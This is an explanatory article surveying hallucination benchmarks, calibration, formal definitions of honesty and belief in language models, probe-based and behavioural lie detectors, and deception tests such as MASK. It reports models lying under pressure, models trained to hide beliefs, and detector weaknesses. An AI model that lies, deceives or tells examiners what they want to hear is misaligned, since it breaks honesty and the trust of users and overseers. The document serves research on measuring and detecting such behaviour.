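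Right-or-wrong grading gives models a reason to guess. A correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so p = 0 and the threshold is also 0. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected value of 1/365 of a point, which is more than abstaining earns. The same holds for systems that can search the web, because guessing still has a positive expected score when the search fails. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but answers that admit ignorance might still score below answers with mistakes on its grading scale. Ten benchmarks are a small, non-random sample, and in some of them guessing does little harm. SWE-bench, for example, asks for software repairs, and in practice a programmer can run the tests and discard a bad repair.

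The argument also depends on developers caring so much about these benchmarks that their models guess in ordinary use. The evidence for this is thin. Kalai and colleagues offer an analogy with students who bluff in exams, rather than an experiment that changes the grading and retrains a model. OpenAI's own example is partly evidence against it, since gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half the questions at a time when most leaderboards still ranked models by accuracy. Developers set the rewards in their own training and can penalise errors however the leaderboards score them. Leaderboards plausibly make this less attractive, because a cautious model looks slightly worse when ranked by accuracy, but this is a weaker claim than saying they are the main reason hallucination persists.

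In the peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call for "open rubric" evaluations, which state the penalty for errors and check whether the system abstains more when the penalty rises. They want to convert existing benchmarks to this format because few people look at separate tests of hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious system may score worse only because it guessed the wrong confidence threshold for answering. However, a system might learn to be careful only when the instructions mention a penalty, and users rarely mention one. A good score would then show that the system can abstain sensibly, but not that it tends to do so in ordinary use.

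### Results on a test that penalises errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a large benchmark of this kind, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software, which an automated agent wrote from authoritative sources. Models work without tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The score runs from −100 to 100 and is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so p = 1 and the implied threshold is 50%. A fourth outcome, "partially correct", covers answers such as "25" when the stored answer is 24.8. It earns zero, the same as abstaining, so a model that is unsure of the decimals is not penalized for rounding.

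When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Scores have risen quickly since then. On the same version of the test, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33 earlier in 2026 and later ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44, far above the zero a model would get by always abstaining.

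Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the older ones. It ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the penalised score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy. The other numbers in the table are approximate and were calculated from the published figures.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
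|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Abstained or partially correct | 10% | 37% |
| Penalised score (p = 1) | 46 | 54 |
| "Hallucination rate" | 69% | 11% |

Fable and Carbon are a real case of the A and B example. Their order changes at a penalty of about 0.54, which is equivalent to a threshold of about 35%. Someone who would accept an answer with a one-in-three chance of being right should prefer Fable, while someone who wants at least even odds should prefer Carbon.

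Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate in the last row as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct. Fable's 69% therefore means that when it fails to produce the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of abstaining, though only about a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong. A model can lower its rate by abstaining more often. MiniCPM5-1B, a small model, had the lowest rate on the older version of the test, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest on the new version, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three on the penalised score, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

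The penalised score has a different weakness, because it combines knowledge and caution in one number. At launch, GPT-5 was one of two models that reached the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Fable's hallucination rate is not much lower, so most of its advantage over GPT-5 must come from knowing more, whereas Carbon's lead over Fable comes entirely from making fewer errors. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that models are getting better at recognising what they don't know.

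Penalties also make scores more sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. If the stored answer is wrong, a system that gives the true one loses the point it deserved and also receives the penalty, so with p = 9 a single bad entry leaves its score ten points too low. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports incorrect stored answers in the original SimpleQA and replaces it with a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

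### Calibration

A system can also answer every question and say how confident it is. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and the frequency of being right. Kalai and colleagues borrow a definition from the statistician Philip Dawid's work on weather forecasts: a forecaster is calibrated if, for every number t, it rains on a fraction t of the days for which the forecast was t. For a system that answers questions,

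P(correct | stated confidence = t) = t, for every t that it uses.

A calibrated system can still be almost uninformative. Consider three systems that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first assigns 60% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence levels don't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The second assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 30% confidence to the other 50, 15 of which are right. It is also calibrated, and much more useful. The third assigns 100% confidence to every answer and is badly calibrated.

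The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average of (r − o)², where r is the stated confidence and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better.

| Stated confidence | Calibrated | Brier score | Points with p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | yes | 0.24 | 0 |
| 90% on half, 30% on half | yes | 0.15 | 30 |
| Always 100% | no | 0.40 | −60 |

The last column assumes that each system answers only when its stated confidence is above the 75% threshold. The system that always states 60% confidence therefore never answers. The system that separates its strong answers from its weak ones answers 50 questions, gets 45 right, and loses 15 points for its five errors.

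The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a system gets the best expected score by reporting its actual confidence. If its actual confidence is q and it reports r, the expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q),

and this is smallest when r = q. With q = 0.7, an accurate report has an expected score of 0.21, while claiming certainty has 0.30. Not every natural-looking rule has this property. If a tester used the plain distance |r − o| instead, the accurate report would have an expected score of 0.42 and the claim of certainty 0.30, so the test would encourage overclaiming.

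A model can be well calibrated internally but poorly calibrated in what it tells users. Kalai and colleagues report that models fresh from pretraining are often well calibrated, and that later training can undo this. Their example is GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where confidence means the probability the model assigns to each option, not anything it says. They also suggest testing behaviour directly by giving a system several confidence thresholds and checking whether it answers when its chance of being right is above each one. The system then doesn't have to produce sentences such as "I'm 1/365 certain that the birthday is March 7th".

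### Abstention under the name of honesty

Some researchers use "honesty" to mean declining to answer when the model doesn't know. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) follow the Analects of Confucius in defining an honest model as one that answers the questions it knows and admits ignorance on the others. They can't directly observe what a model knows, so they infer it from whether the model answers correctly.

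Their scores compare a model before and after training. Prudence is the share of abstentions among the questions that neither version answers correctly. Over-conservativeness is the share of questions that the original model answered correctly but the trained model declines. The honesty score is

½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, and B is the same model after further training. Of the 60 questions A got right, B answers 50 correctly and declines 10. Of the 40 that A got wrong, B declines 30 and still gets 10 wrong. B's prudence is 30/40, or 75%, its over-conservativeness is 10/60, or 17%, and its honesty score is 79%. A model would score 50% if it never declined, always declined, or declined at random and otherwise answered as before, so this measure handles the silent system better than a penalty does.

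Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B, an openly available model, on 8,000 trivia questions. Telling the model in the prompt that it could decline raised its honesty score from 50% to 61%. Their best training method raised it to 76%, with prudence at 68% and over-conservativeness at 16%, while accuracy fell from 74% to 69%. On 1,000 questions about scientific papers too recent for the model to have seen, the original model never declined, and the trained one declined 86% of the time. One of their methods set a low threshold for knowing an answer, because its training data treated a question as known if the model got it right in at least one of ten attempts.

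*When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) uses "honesty" even more loosely, measuring it on TruthfulQA as the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. By this formula, GPT-3 with the "helpful" prompt would score 36.8% (58.1% × 63.3%), even though only 21.4% of its answers were both truthful and informative.

These scores don't measure what the system believes, which is central to honesty in the ordinary sense. If a model has learned a false answer and sincerely repeats it, Yang and colleagues' score counts that as a failure of prudence. They reply that a wrong answer to a general trivia question is more likely to be invented than believed. That is reasonable for trivia but not for popular misconceptions. A model that pretends not to know an answer is lying, but if it did so both before and after training, the score would count this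 as prudence.

They also set aside the possibility that a model knows the right answer and gives a wrong one, reasoning that models in 2023 rarely did this unless someone prompted or trained them to. The formula therefore doesn't penalize it. If a model, after training, gave a deliberately false answer to every question it had previously got right and declined all the rest, its prudence would be 100%, its over-conservativeness 0%, and its honesty score 100%. Its accuracy, which Yang and colleagues report separately, would fall to zero, but the same would happen if the model had forgotten the answers.

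## Honesty: saying what the system believes

Evans defines honesty by belief rather than by abstention: an AI system is honest if it asserts only what it believes. For every statement S, an honest system satisfies the rule

states(S) ⇒ the system believes S.

An honest system says only what it believes, whether or not its beliefs are true. If it says that the Earth is round, then it believes this, and Evans adds that it will not say the opposite later in the conversation. A system that says nothing counts as both honest and truthful, so an honest system can still be unhelpful.

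### Four combinations of truth and belief

A statement can be true or false, and its speaker can believe it or not. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, use these names for the four cases:

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes it | objective truth | erroneous truth |
| The speaker doesn't believe it | erroneous lie | objective lie |

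An "erroneous truth" is an honest mistake, and an "erroneous lie" is a lie that happens to be true. Icard and colleagues take their example from a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, believes that his comrade Ramon is hiding at his family's house. When his interrogators ask where Ramon is, he says Madrid, which is an objective lie. When they press him, he names the cemetery, which he also believes is false. This is an erroneous lie, because Ramon really is at the cemetery, where the interrogators find and kill him. Both answers are dishonest, but the second would pass a test of truthfulness because it is true.

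Evans describes an AI system in the same position, which believes that the Earth is flat but says that it is round to do better on a science quiz. Its answer is truthful but dishonest. If it said that the Earth is flat, it would be honest but untruthful. The system gets full marks only because it is good at working out what the examiner wants to hear. If the examiner were a flat-earther, the system would have the same reason to say that the Earth is flat.

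Separate scores for truthfulness and honesty don't determine how many statements fall into each of the four cases. Suppose a system makes 100 statements, of which 90 are true and 90 match its beliefs. It might believe all 90 true statements and know that the other 10 are false, so that every falsehood is a lie. Or it might believe 80 true statements and all 10 false ones, and disbelieve 10 statements that happen to be true, so that none of its falsehoods is a lie. Both systems score 90% on each measure and make 10 statements they disbelieve, but the second is also misinformed.

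### Honesty in a causal model

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues define truthfulness and honesty mathematically. They describe the world as a set of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each value of a variable given its causes. Their running example is an AI weather reporter that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then answers a question about the weather. The measurements don't include sunshine, but sunshine affects them, so the AI may be able to infer it.

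The definitions need two such models. M\* is the true model of the environment, and Mᴬ is the agent's subjective model, which represents its beliefs. Let Y be the variable the question is about, D the agent's answer, and o everything the agent observes before answering.

Definition 5 (truthfulness): the answer D = y is truthful if and only if Y = y.

Under Definition 6 (honesty), the answer D = y is honest if and only if Pᴬ(Y = y | o) ≥ Pᴬ(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′.

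Pᴬ is the probability according to Mᴬ, so an honest answer is one that the agent considers at least as probable as any other. Even an agent that knows very little can always give an honest answer. But an agent is truthful or honest only if all its answers are, and if this remains so under every change to the environment.

Friedl and colleagues give an example in which the probabilities are 0.6 for sunshine, 0.2 for rain and 0.2 for fog. Suppose these are the reporter's credences, or degrees of belief, before it reads a report of no wind. The third column of the table gives made-up probabilities of that report in each kind of weather, according to the reporter's subjective model.

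| | Credence before the report | Probability of a "no wind" reading | Credence after the report | Credence after learning that the gauge has jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

To update its credences, the reporter multiplies the first two columns and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For fog, this gives 0.18/(0.12 + 0.02 + 0.18), or about 0.56, so the honest answer is "fog".

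Suppose the wind gauge has jammed and shows "no wind" in all weathers. If the sun is shining, the reporter's honest answer is "fog", which is false, and it would be dishonest to say "sunshine" even though that is true. The reporter has read the gauge correctly, but its model is wrong about what caused the reading. Once the reporter learns about the jam, the reading is no longer evidence about the weather, so its credences return to their starting values and "sunshine" becomes the honest answer. On a foggy day, learning about the jam would change its honest answer from true to false. But over many days, a reporter with no other evidence would be right 60% of the time if it knew about the jam, compared with 20% if it didn't.

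Rewarding true answers also encourages honest ones. If the reporter earns one point for each true answer, then before it learns about the jam, its expected score is 0.56 for saying "fog" and 0.38 for saying "sunshine". This depends on a judge who knows the weather. Friedl and colleagues prove that such training can't guarantee honesty if the judge makes mistakes outside the training conditions.

### When honest answers are also true

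An honest answer can be false because the agent lacks information or because it has a poor model of the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with football referees deciding whether a player is offside. One referee trusts his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time. He will occasionally repeat a wrong call, but nobody in his position could do better. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he overrules them because he thinks someone has bribed them. He has all the information he needs, so his wrong calls come from his poor model of the world.

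Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information will give only correct best guesses. Its honest policies (rules for choosing answers) are then exactly its truthful ones.

"Enough information" is a demanding condition. For everything the agent might observe, one value of Y must be the most likely and almost certainly the true one. Friedl and colleagues call this being "in a position to correctly guess". They prove that this is equivalent to being in a position to know, which means that the observations give the true value a probability of 1 in M\*. The referee with the 99% accurate linesmen doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to him, however capable he is.

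They measure capability by regret, the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the paper's co-authors. If an agent's regret stays below δ under a wide range of changes to the environment, its probabilities must be within about Kδ of the true ones, where K is a constant for that environment. The true value of Y has probability 1 in M\*, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − Kδ. When Kδ is below ½, the agent finds the true value more probable than any other, so its best guess is correct. If K is 10, for example, a regret below 0.05 would be enough. But K tends to grow with the number of variables, so the threshold could be extremely strict in a complicated environment.

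The theorem also has some technical assumptions. It covers almost all environments in which the agent makes one decision and receives one reward. The best policy must change when the probabilities in the environment change, since otherwise an agent could do well without learning them. The answer must not affect the reward by changing the world, which excludes a system whose forecast of a bank run could cause one. M\* and Mᴬ must contain the same variables, so the agent must have exactly the concepts that people have. The agent must also not be mistaken about what it observes.

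If these conditions hold, evaluators can test an agent's honesty by checking whether its answers are true. This is most plausible for settled facts that a capable system has had every opportunity to learn, and much less plausible for forecasts and scientific disputes, where the evidence is compatible with more than one answer. The theorem implies that capable agents will give true answers if they are honest, but not that they will be honest.

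### Best guesses that sound certain

Definition 6 allows an agent to assert something it thinks is probably false, as with the city that had a 40% probability. If its credences in three possible answers are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, it can flatly assert the first, though most listeners would assume it was fairly confident. The problem gets worse as the number of possible answers grows. With 365 possible birthdays, an answer could count as honest with a credence barely above 1/365.

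The honest answer can also depend on how the question divides the possibilities. Suppose the three credences are for sunshine, light rain and heavy rain. If someone asks what the weather is like, the honest answer is "sunshine". If they ask whether it is raining, the honest answer is "yes", because the two kinds of rain have a combined credence of 0.66. An agent giving both answers would be perfectly honest by Definition 6, although Evans expected an honest system not to contradict itself in this way.

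Friedl and colleagues list four ways an uncertain agent can interpret a question. The table shows each one for an agent that assigns credences of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 to temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees.

| What the question might mean | Honest answer |
|---|---|
| Is there a value that you believe to be the right one? | no |
| What is your credence in each value? | 34%, 33% and 33% |
| What is your expected value, the average weighted by your credences? | 19.9 degrees |
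| What is your best guess? | 10 degrees |

They assume the last interpretation and say that the others would need different definitions of honesty. One of their reasons is that language models make ordinary assertions in conversation instead of reporting probabilities. But this seems to count against their choice, because people in conversation usually take a flat assertion to mean that the speaker believes it. Definition 6 fits a multiple-choice exam better, since everyone there understands that an answer may be a guess. In conversation, saying "my best guess is 10 degrees" would easily avoid the problem. An agent that reports its actual credence of 34% is also honest, though it is badly calibrated if such answers turn out to be right half the time.

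Icard and colleagues define honesty using logic rather than probabilities. Each speaker has a belief base, a set of claims the speaker takes to be true. An assertion is honest if the belief base supports its content and dishonest otherwise. If the agent with credences of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 has no settled belief about the temperature, any unhedged answer is dishonest. This definition is stricter than Definition 6 and closer to how people ordinarily use the word "honest".

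But this definition counts a speaker as disbelieving anything the belief base doesn't support. The undecided agent would therefore disbelieve all three temperatures, even though it knows one of them is right. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent a speaker who believes neither a statement nor its negation, and so can't represent "bullshit", which means asserting something in that state. This is a serious limitation for language models, because a model that makes up a stranger's birthday may well have no belief about the date. Definition 6 could count the answer as an honest guess, and the logic-based definition would count it as a lie, but neither seems right.

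### Do language models have beliefs?

The example tells us what the weather reporter believes, but we have no such record of a real language model's beliefs. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference on AI safety, say that researchers can sometimes examine a model's internals to find out what it assesses as true. They can then distinguish dishonesty (stating something the model "believes" to be false) from incompetence (stating a falsehood that the model assesses as true). Without this insight, honesty is "operationally undefined".

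Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences of words. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and we came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

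This is a good reply to the claim that predicting text rules out having beliefs, but it doesn't show that any model has them, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that none may. Evans raises a puzzle that is harder to dismiss. If GPT-3 accurately predicts that a scientist would answer "yes" to a question and a layperson "no", does it know that the right answer is "yes"? It needs both predictions to imitate human writing, and a sceptic could say that it knows what various people would say without having a view of its own.

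### Four conditions for a belief

Economists and philosophers often infer people's beliefs from their choices. If someone prefers to win a dollar if P is true rather than a dollar if Q is true, they presumably consider P more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for language models, which can't receive the money and might not want it. But researchers can see everything that happens inside a model and change it at will, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false. They propose four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like:

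| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things that the model should know. | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true. |
| Coherence | It respects logic and probability, and doesn't depend on wording. | If "Paris is in France" gets 0.9, "Paris is not in France" gets 0.1. |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for every subject. | It works for the locations of cities and for the sizes of numbers. |
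| Use | It helps to determine what the model does. | The model draws on it when choosing what to write. |

These conditions come in degrees, and people don't fully satisfy them either. Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because we attribute beliefs to a model to explain its success, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. Accuracy also provides a starting point, just as someone learning an unknown language begins with remarks about the rain or the chairs in the room, where the speaker is probably right, and only later tries to identify the speaker's mistakes.

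Accuracy alone does not show that a representation tracks truth, because researchers have to test it on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties. For example, a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as accurate on uncontroversial statements as a representation of truth. If an evaluator used that representation of popular belief to measure honesty, a model that correctly rejected a popular myth would appear to be lying.

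Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's credences in the two should add up to 1. However, the set of things that most Westerners believe might also be fairly coherent, so a coherent representation may not capture what the model itself believes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore want a representation to meet all four conditions. Use seems especially important for honesty, because a representation that has no effect on the model's behaviour is hardly a belief that the model could hide or reveal.

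### Reading beliefs from internal activations

To look for such a representation, researchers usually train a probe on the model's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a sentence. From these numbers alone, the probe predicts whether the model takes the sentence to be true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on their own datasets. But those datasets contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" and none like "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein added negations and found that accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. Training the probes on other negated sentences didn't help. A method by Collin Burns and colleagues, which looks for coherence and doesn't require statements labeled true or false, also proved fragile.

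These failures show that the probes weren't reading beliefs reliably, but the models might still have had beliefs that a better probe could find. Bao and colleagues suggest that success depends more on the model than on the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the corresponding negative ones, using models from Llama-2-7B to the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. They counted a probe as successful if it ranked true statements above false ones more often than chance. This is a reasonable test for a trace of a representation shared by affirmative and negative statements, but a probe that barely passed would be useless for judging whether a particular answer was honest.

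*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) finds that a probe's reading of a statement also depends on the premise before it. Some sensitivity to context is desirable, since anyone who learns that it has rained should become more confident that the ground is wet. But if the context is a story or a request to play a character, the probe's reading might reflect what is true in the story instead of what the model believes about the world.

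### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

The alternative is to treat belief as a pattern in what a model does. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can attribute beliefs to animals because this helps us predict their behaviour. The paper tests whether a model's answers stay the same when a question is reworded, and whether the model accepts what follows from its other answers. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) finds that models can show consistent beliefs on the questions tested, but warns that answers to questions give only limited evidence of belief and that the consistency may not extend to other settings. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also takes consistent answers as the sign of belief, and reports that larger models pass its consistency checks more often.

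Consistent answers to similar questions could come from habit, so Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infers a single degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and tests whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For example, a model with an inferred credence of 0.8 in a claim should act on it when told to do so only if more than 70% confident, but not when the threshold is 90%. Smolin concludes that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that predictability broadly increases with capability. This weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's case against behavioural methods, since a tester can state a pay-off without delivering it. An evaluation of honesty may need only a belief that predicts behaviour, even if this doesn't settle whether models really have beliefs.

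Many tests use a much simpler criterion. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it "otherwise answers correctly". This is practical, but it covers only one of the four combinations, a false statement that the speaker disbelieves, and only when someone has told the model to deceive. The system that believes the Earth is flat but says it is round would not count as lying, because its answer is correct.

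Testers must also decide which context reveals the model's belief. Suppose a model names the right capital when asked neutrally, but the wrong one when asked to play a confused tourist. Some studies would call the wrong answer a lie because the model believes otherwise in another context. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where the statement is made. They point out that role-play might lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief temporarily.

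The same problem affects models that researchers have trained to lie in order to test lie detectors. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe that it is blue, might have changed its belief, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

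They therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning. One believes the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*. When asked directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender. This is unusually good evidence of belief because the belief guides a different task, as Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use requires.

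Cooney and colleagues then tried four lie detectors. Three relied on internal activations or on the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. When models lied because a prompt told them to, these three had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the models with trained-in lies, their medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, perhaps because the detectors had learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie instead of a conflict between statement and belief. The fourth detector, a language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. This score is partly an artefact, because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose beliefs showed up in that reasoning.

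They describe this as a kind of circularity. Researchers can't check a lie detector without knowing what the model believes, and finding that out is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies they can expose in some other way. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, such as a claim that the model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain goal.

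## Lying and deception, and how tests detect them

People often say things they don't believe without lying. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon analyses the most common definition of lying, on which a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the hearer will accept it as true. An actor who tells the audience that he is the Prince of Denmark doesn't believe it, but he isn't lying, because he isn't trying to make the audience believe it.

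Following Mahon, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) define deception in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. A lie therefore counts as deception only if it causes a false belief. Pablo lied when he told his interrogators that Ramon was in the cemetery, but he didn't deceive them, because Ramon really was there.

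### Five ways to leave someone misinformed

Suppose a chatbot is selling a car that has been in a crash, and the buyer ends up thinking that it hasn't.

| What the chatbot does | What it believes | Name | Lie? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "It has never crashed" | it crashed | lie | yes | yes |
| Says "The bodywork is flawless", which is true after repairs, to suggest there was no crash | it crashed | misleading truth | no | yes |
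| Keeps quiet about the crash so that the buyer won't find out | it crashed | omission | no | yes |
| Says "It has never crashed" | it never crashed, because the records are wrong | honest error | no | no |
| Says "It has never crashed" without having checked | nothing either way | indifference to truth | no | yes |

The two definitions differ in the last row. Lying requires believing that the statement is false, but deceiving only requires not believing that it is true. A chatbot that invents a clean history to make a sale can therefore deceive without lying.

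On Mahon's account, omissions can't be lies because a lie requires an utterance. Silence can count as an utterance if people have agreed on it as a signal, as when two smugglers decide that silence on the radio means the coast is clear. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes a philosopher who also distinguishes lies from misleading truths, misleading actions and deliberate withholding.

Philosophers disagree about whether a lie needs an intention to deceive. *Lying and Deception* reports that several have recently argued that it doesn't. For example, a defendant might deny in court what everyone has just watched him do on video. He can't hope to fool anybody, yet most people would call his denial a lie. Researchers who test language models also differ on whether to require an intention to deceive.

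### Intention in a causal game

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues formally defined deception in terms of agents' behaviour alone. Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A signaller has a 90% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. It knows its type and either defends its position or retreats. A target sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets two points for avoiding an attack and one more for doing what suits its type, which for a weak signaller is retreating.

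| Weak signaller's points | Target attacks | Target doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retreats | 1 | 3 |
| Defends | 0 | 2 |

The target's best policy is to attack only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller then gets one point for retreating and two for defending, so it defends, and the target doesn't attack it.

Under this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false. The target would attack a signaller it knew to be weak, but not one it knew to be strong. Here it does not attack, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

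An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. We can test this by asking whether the agent would be content with the other policy if the outcome were going to happen anyway. For example, if the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would get three points for retreating and only two for defending. It would then retreat, so its reason for defending is to prevent the attack.

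S deceives T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S doesn't believe φ.

The weak signaller meets all three conditions. Suppose instead that a weak signaller gets its extra point for defending rather than retreating. It would then defend even if no attack were possible, since defending would earn three points instead of two. The target is just as mistaken as before, but the signaller hasn't deceived it, because the false belief is a by-product. This seems right for a soldier who doesn't know that anyone is watching, but less so for one who would have defended anyway and is also glad to fool the enemy.

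Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks the three conditions in every possible state of a small game. Their agents learned deceptive policies in both games they tried without the check, but learned the best honest policy with it. However, the program requires information about each agent's points and what it would do in other circumstances, and nobody has this information for a language model.

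A tester can still approximate the test for intention. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes deception meant to change what another mind believes from simpler kinds, such as a stick insect's camouflage or a dog's habit of whining at the door to be let out to play. Its machine learning example is a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice. The model has probably learned a reflex and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A tester could check this by changing what the prompt says about Alice's beliefs and seeing whether the answers change, but few published tests do anything similar.

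### MASK

*The MASK Benchmark*, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in March 2025, uses Mahon's definition. It has 1,500 examples, 500 of which its developers keep private. Each example is about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and has a human-written pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false without ordering it to lie. In one prompt, the model plays a staffer on Joe Biden's re-election campaign, and a voter asks whether Biden kept his promise to cancel $10,000 of student debt per person.

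The test then runs in three steps.

1. The model answers the pressure prompt. In a separate conversation, it answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times, plus two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no.
2. Another language model, the judge, maps each reply to a value of the proposition. "Some people say" counts as taking no position, while "all scientific evidence indicates" counts as taking one. If the neutral replies conflict, the model has no belief.
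3. A program compares the pressured statement S with the belief B. If S ≠ B, the model has lied. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie). A separate accuracy score compares B with the truth.

When the developers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic judge's 86.4% of the time, so about one verdict in seven is doubtful. With only 150 examples, the agreement rate is uncertain by five or six percentage points either way. Some errors will cancel out in an average, but a one-point gap between two models is little evidence of a real difference.

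The developers tested 30 models. Among the ten in the main table, the lying rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The table below shows five models from the paper's full results. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of lies among cases where the model had a belief and took a position.

| | Lied | Honest | Evaded or had no belief | Lies among clear cases |
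|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% | 27.7% | 38.9% | 55% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 49% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, lied less often than any of the ten models in the main table, but it was also honest less often than any of them. Llama 3.1 405B had the second-lowest lying rate in the main table, mostly because half its replies counted as neither honest nor lying. Among replies that were clearly one or the other, it was no more honest than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

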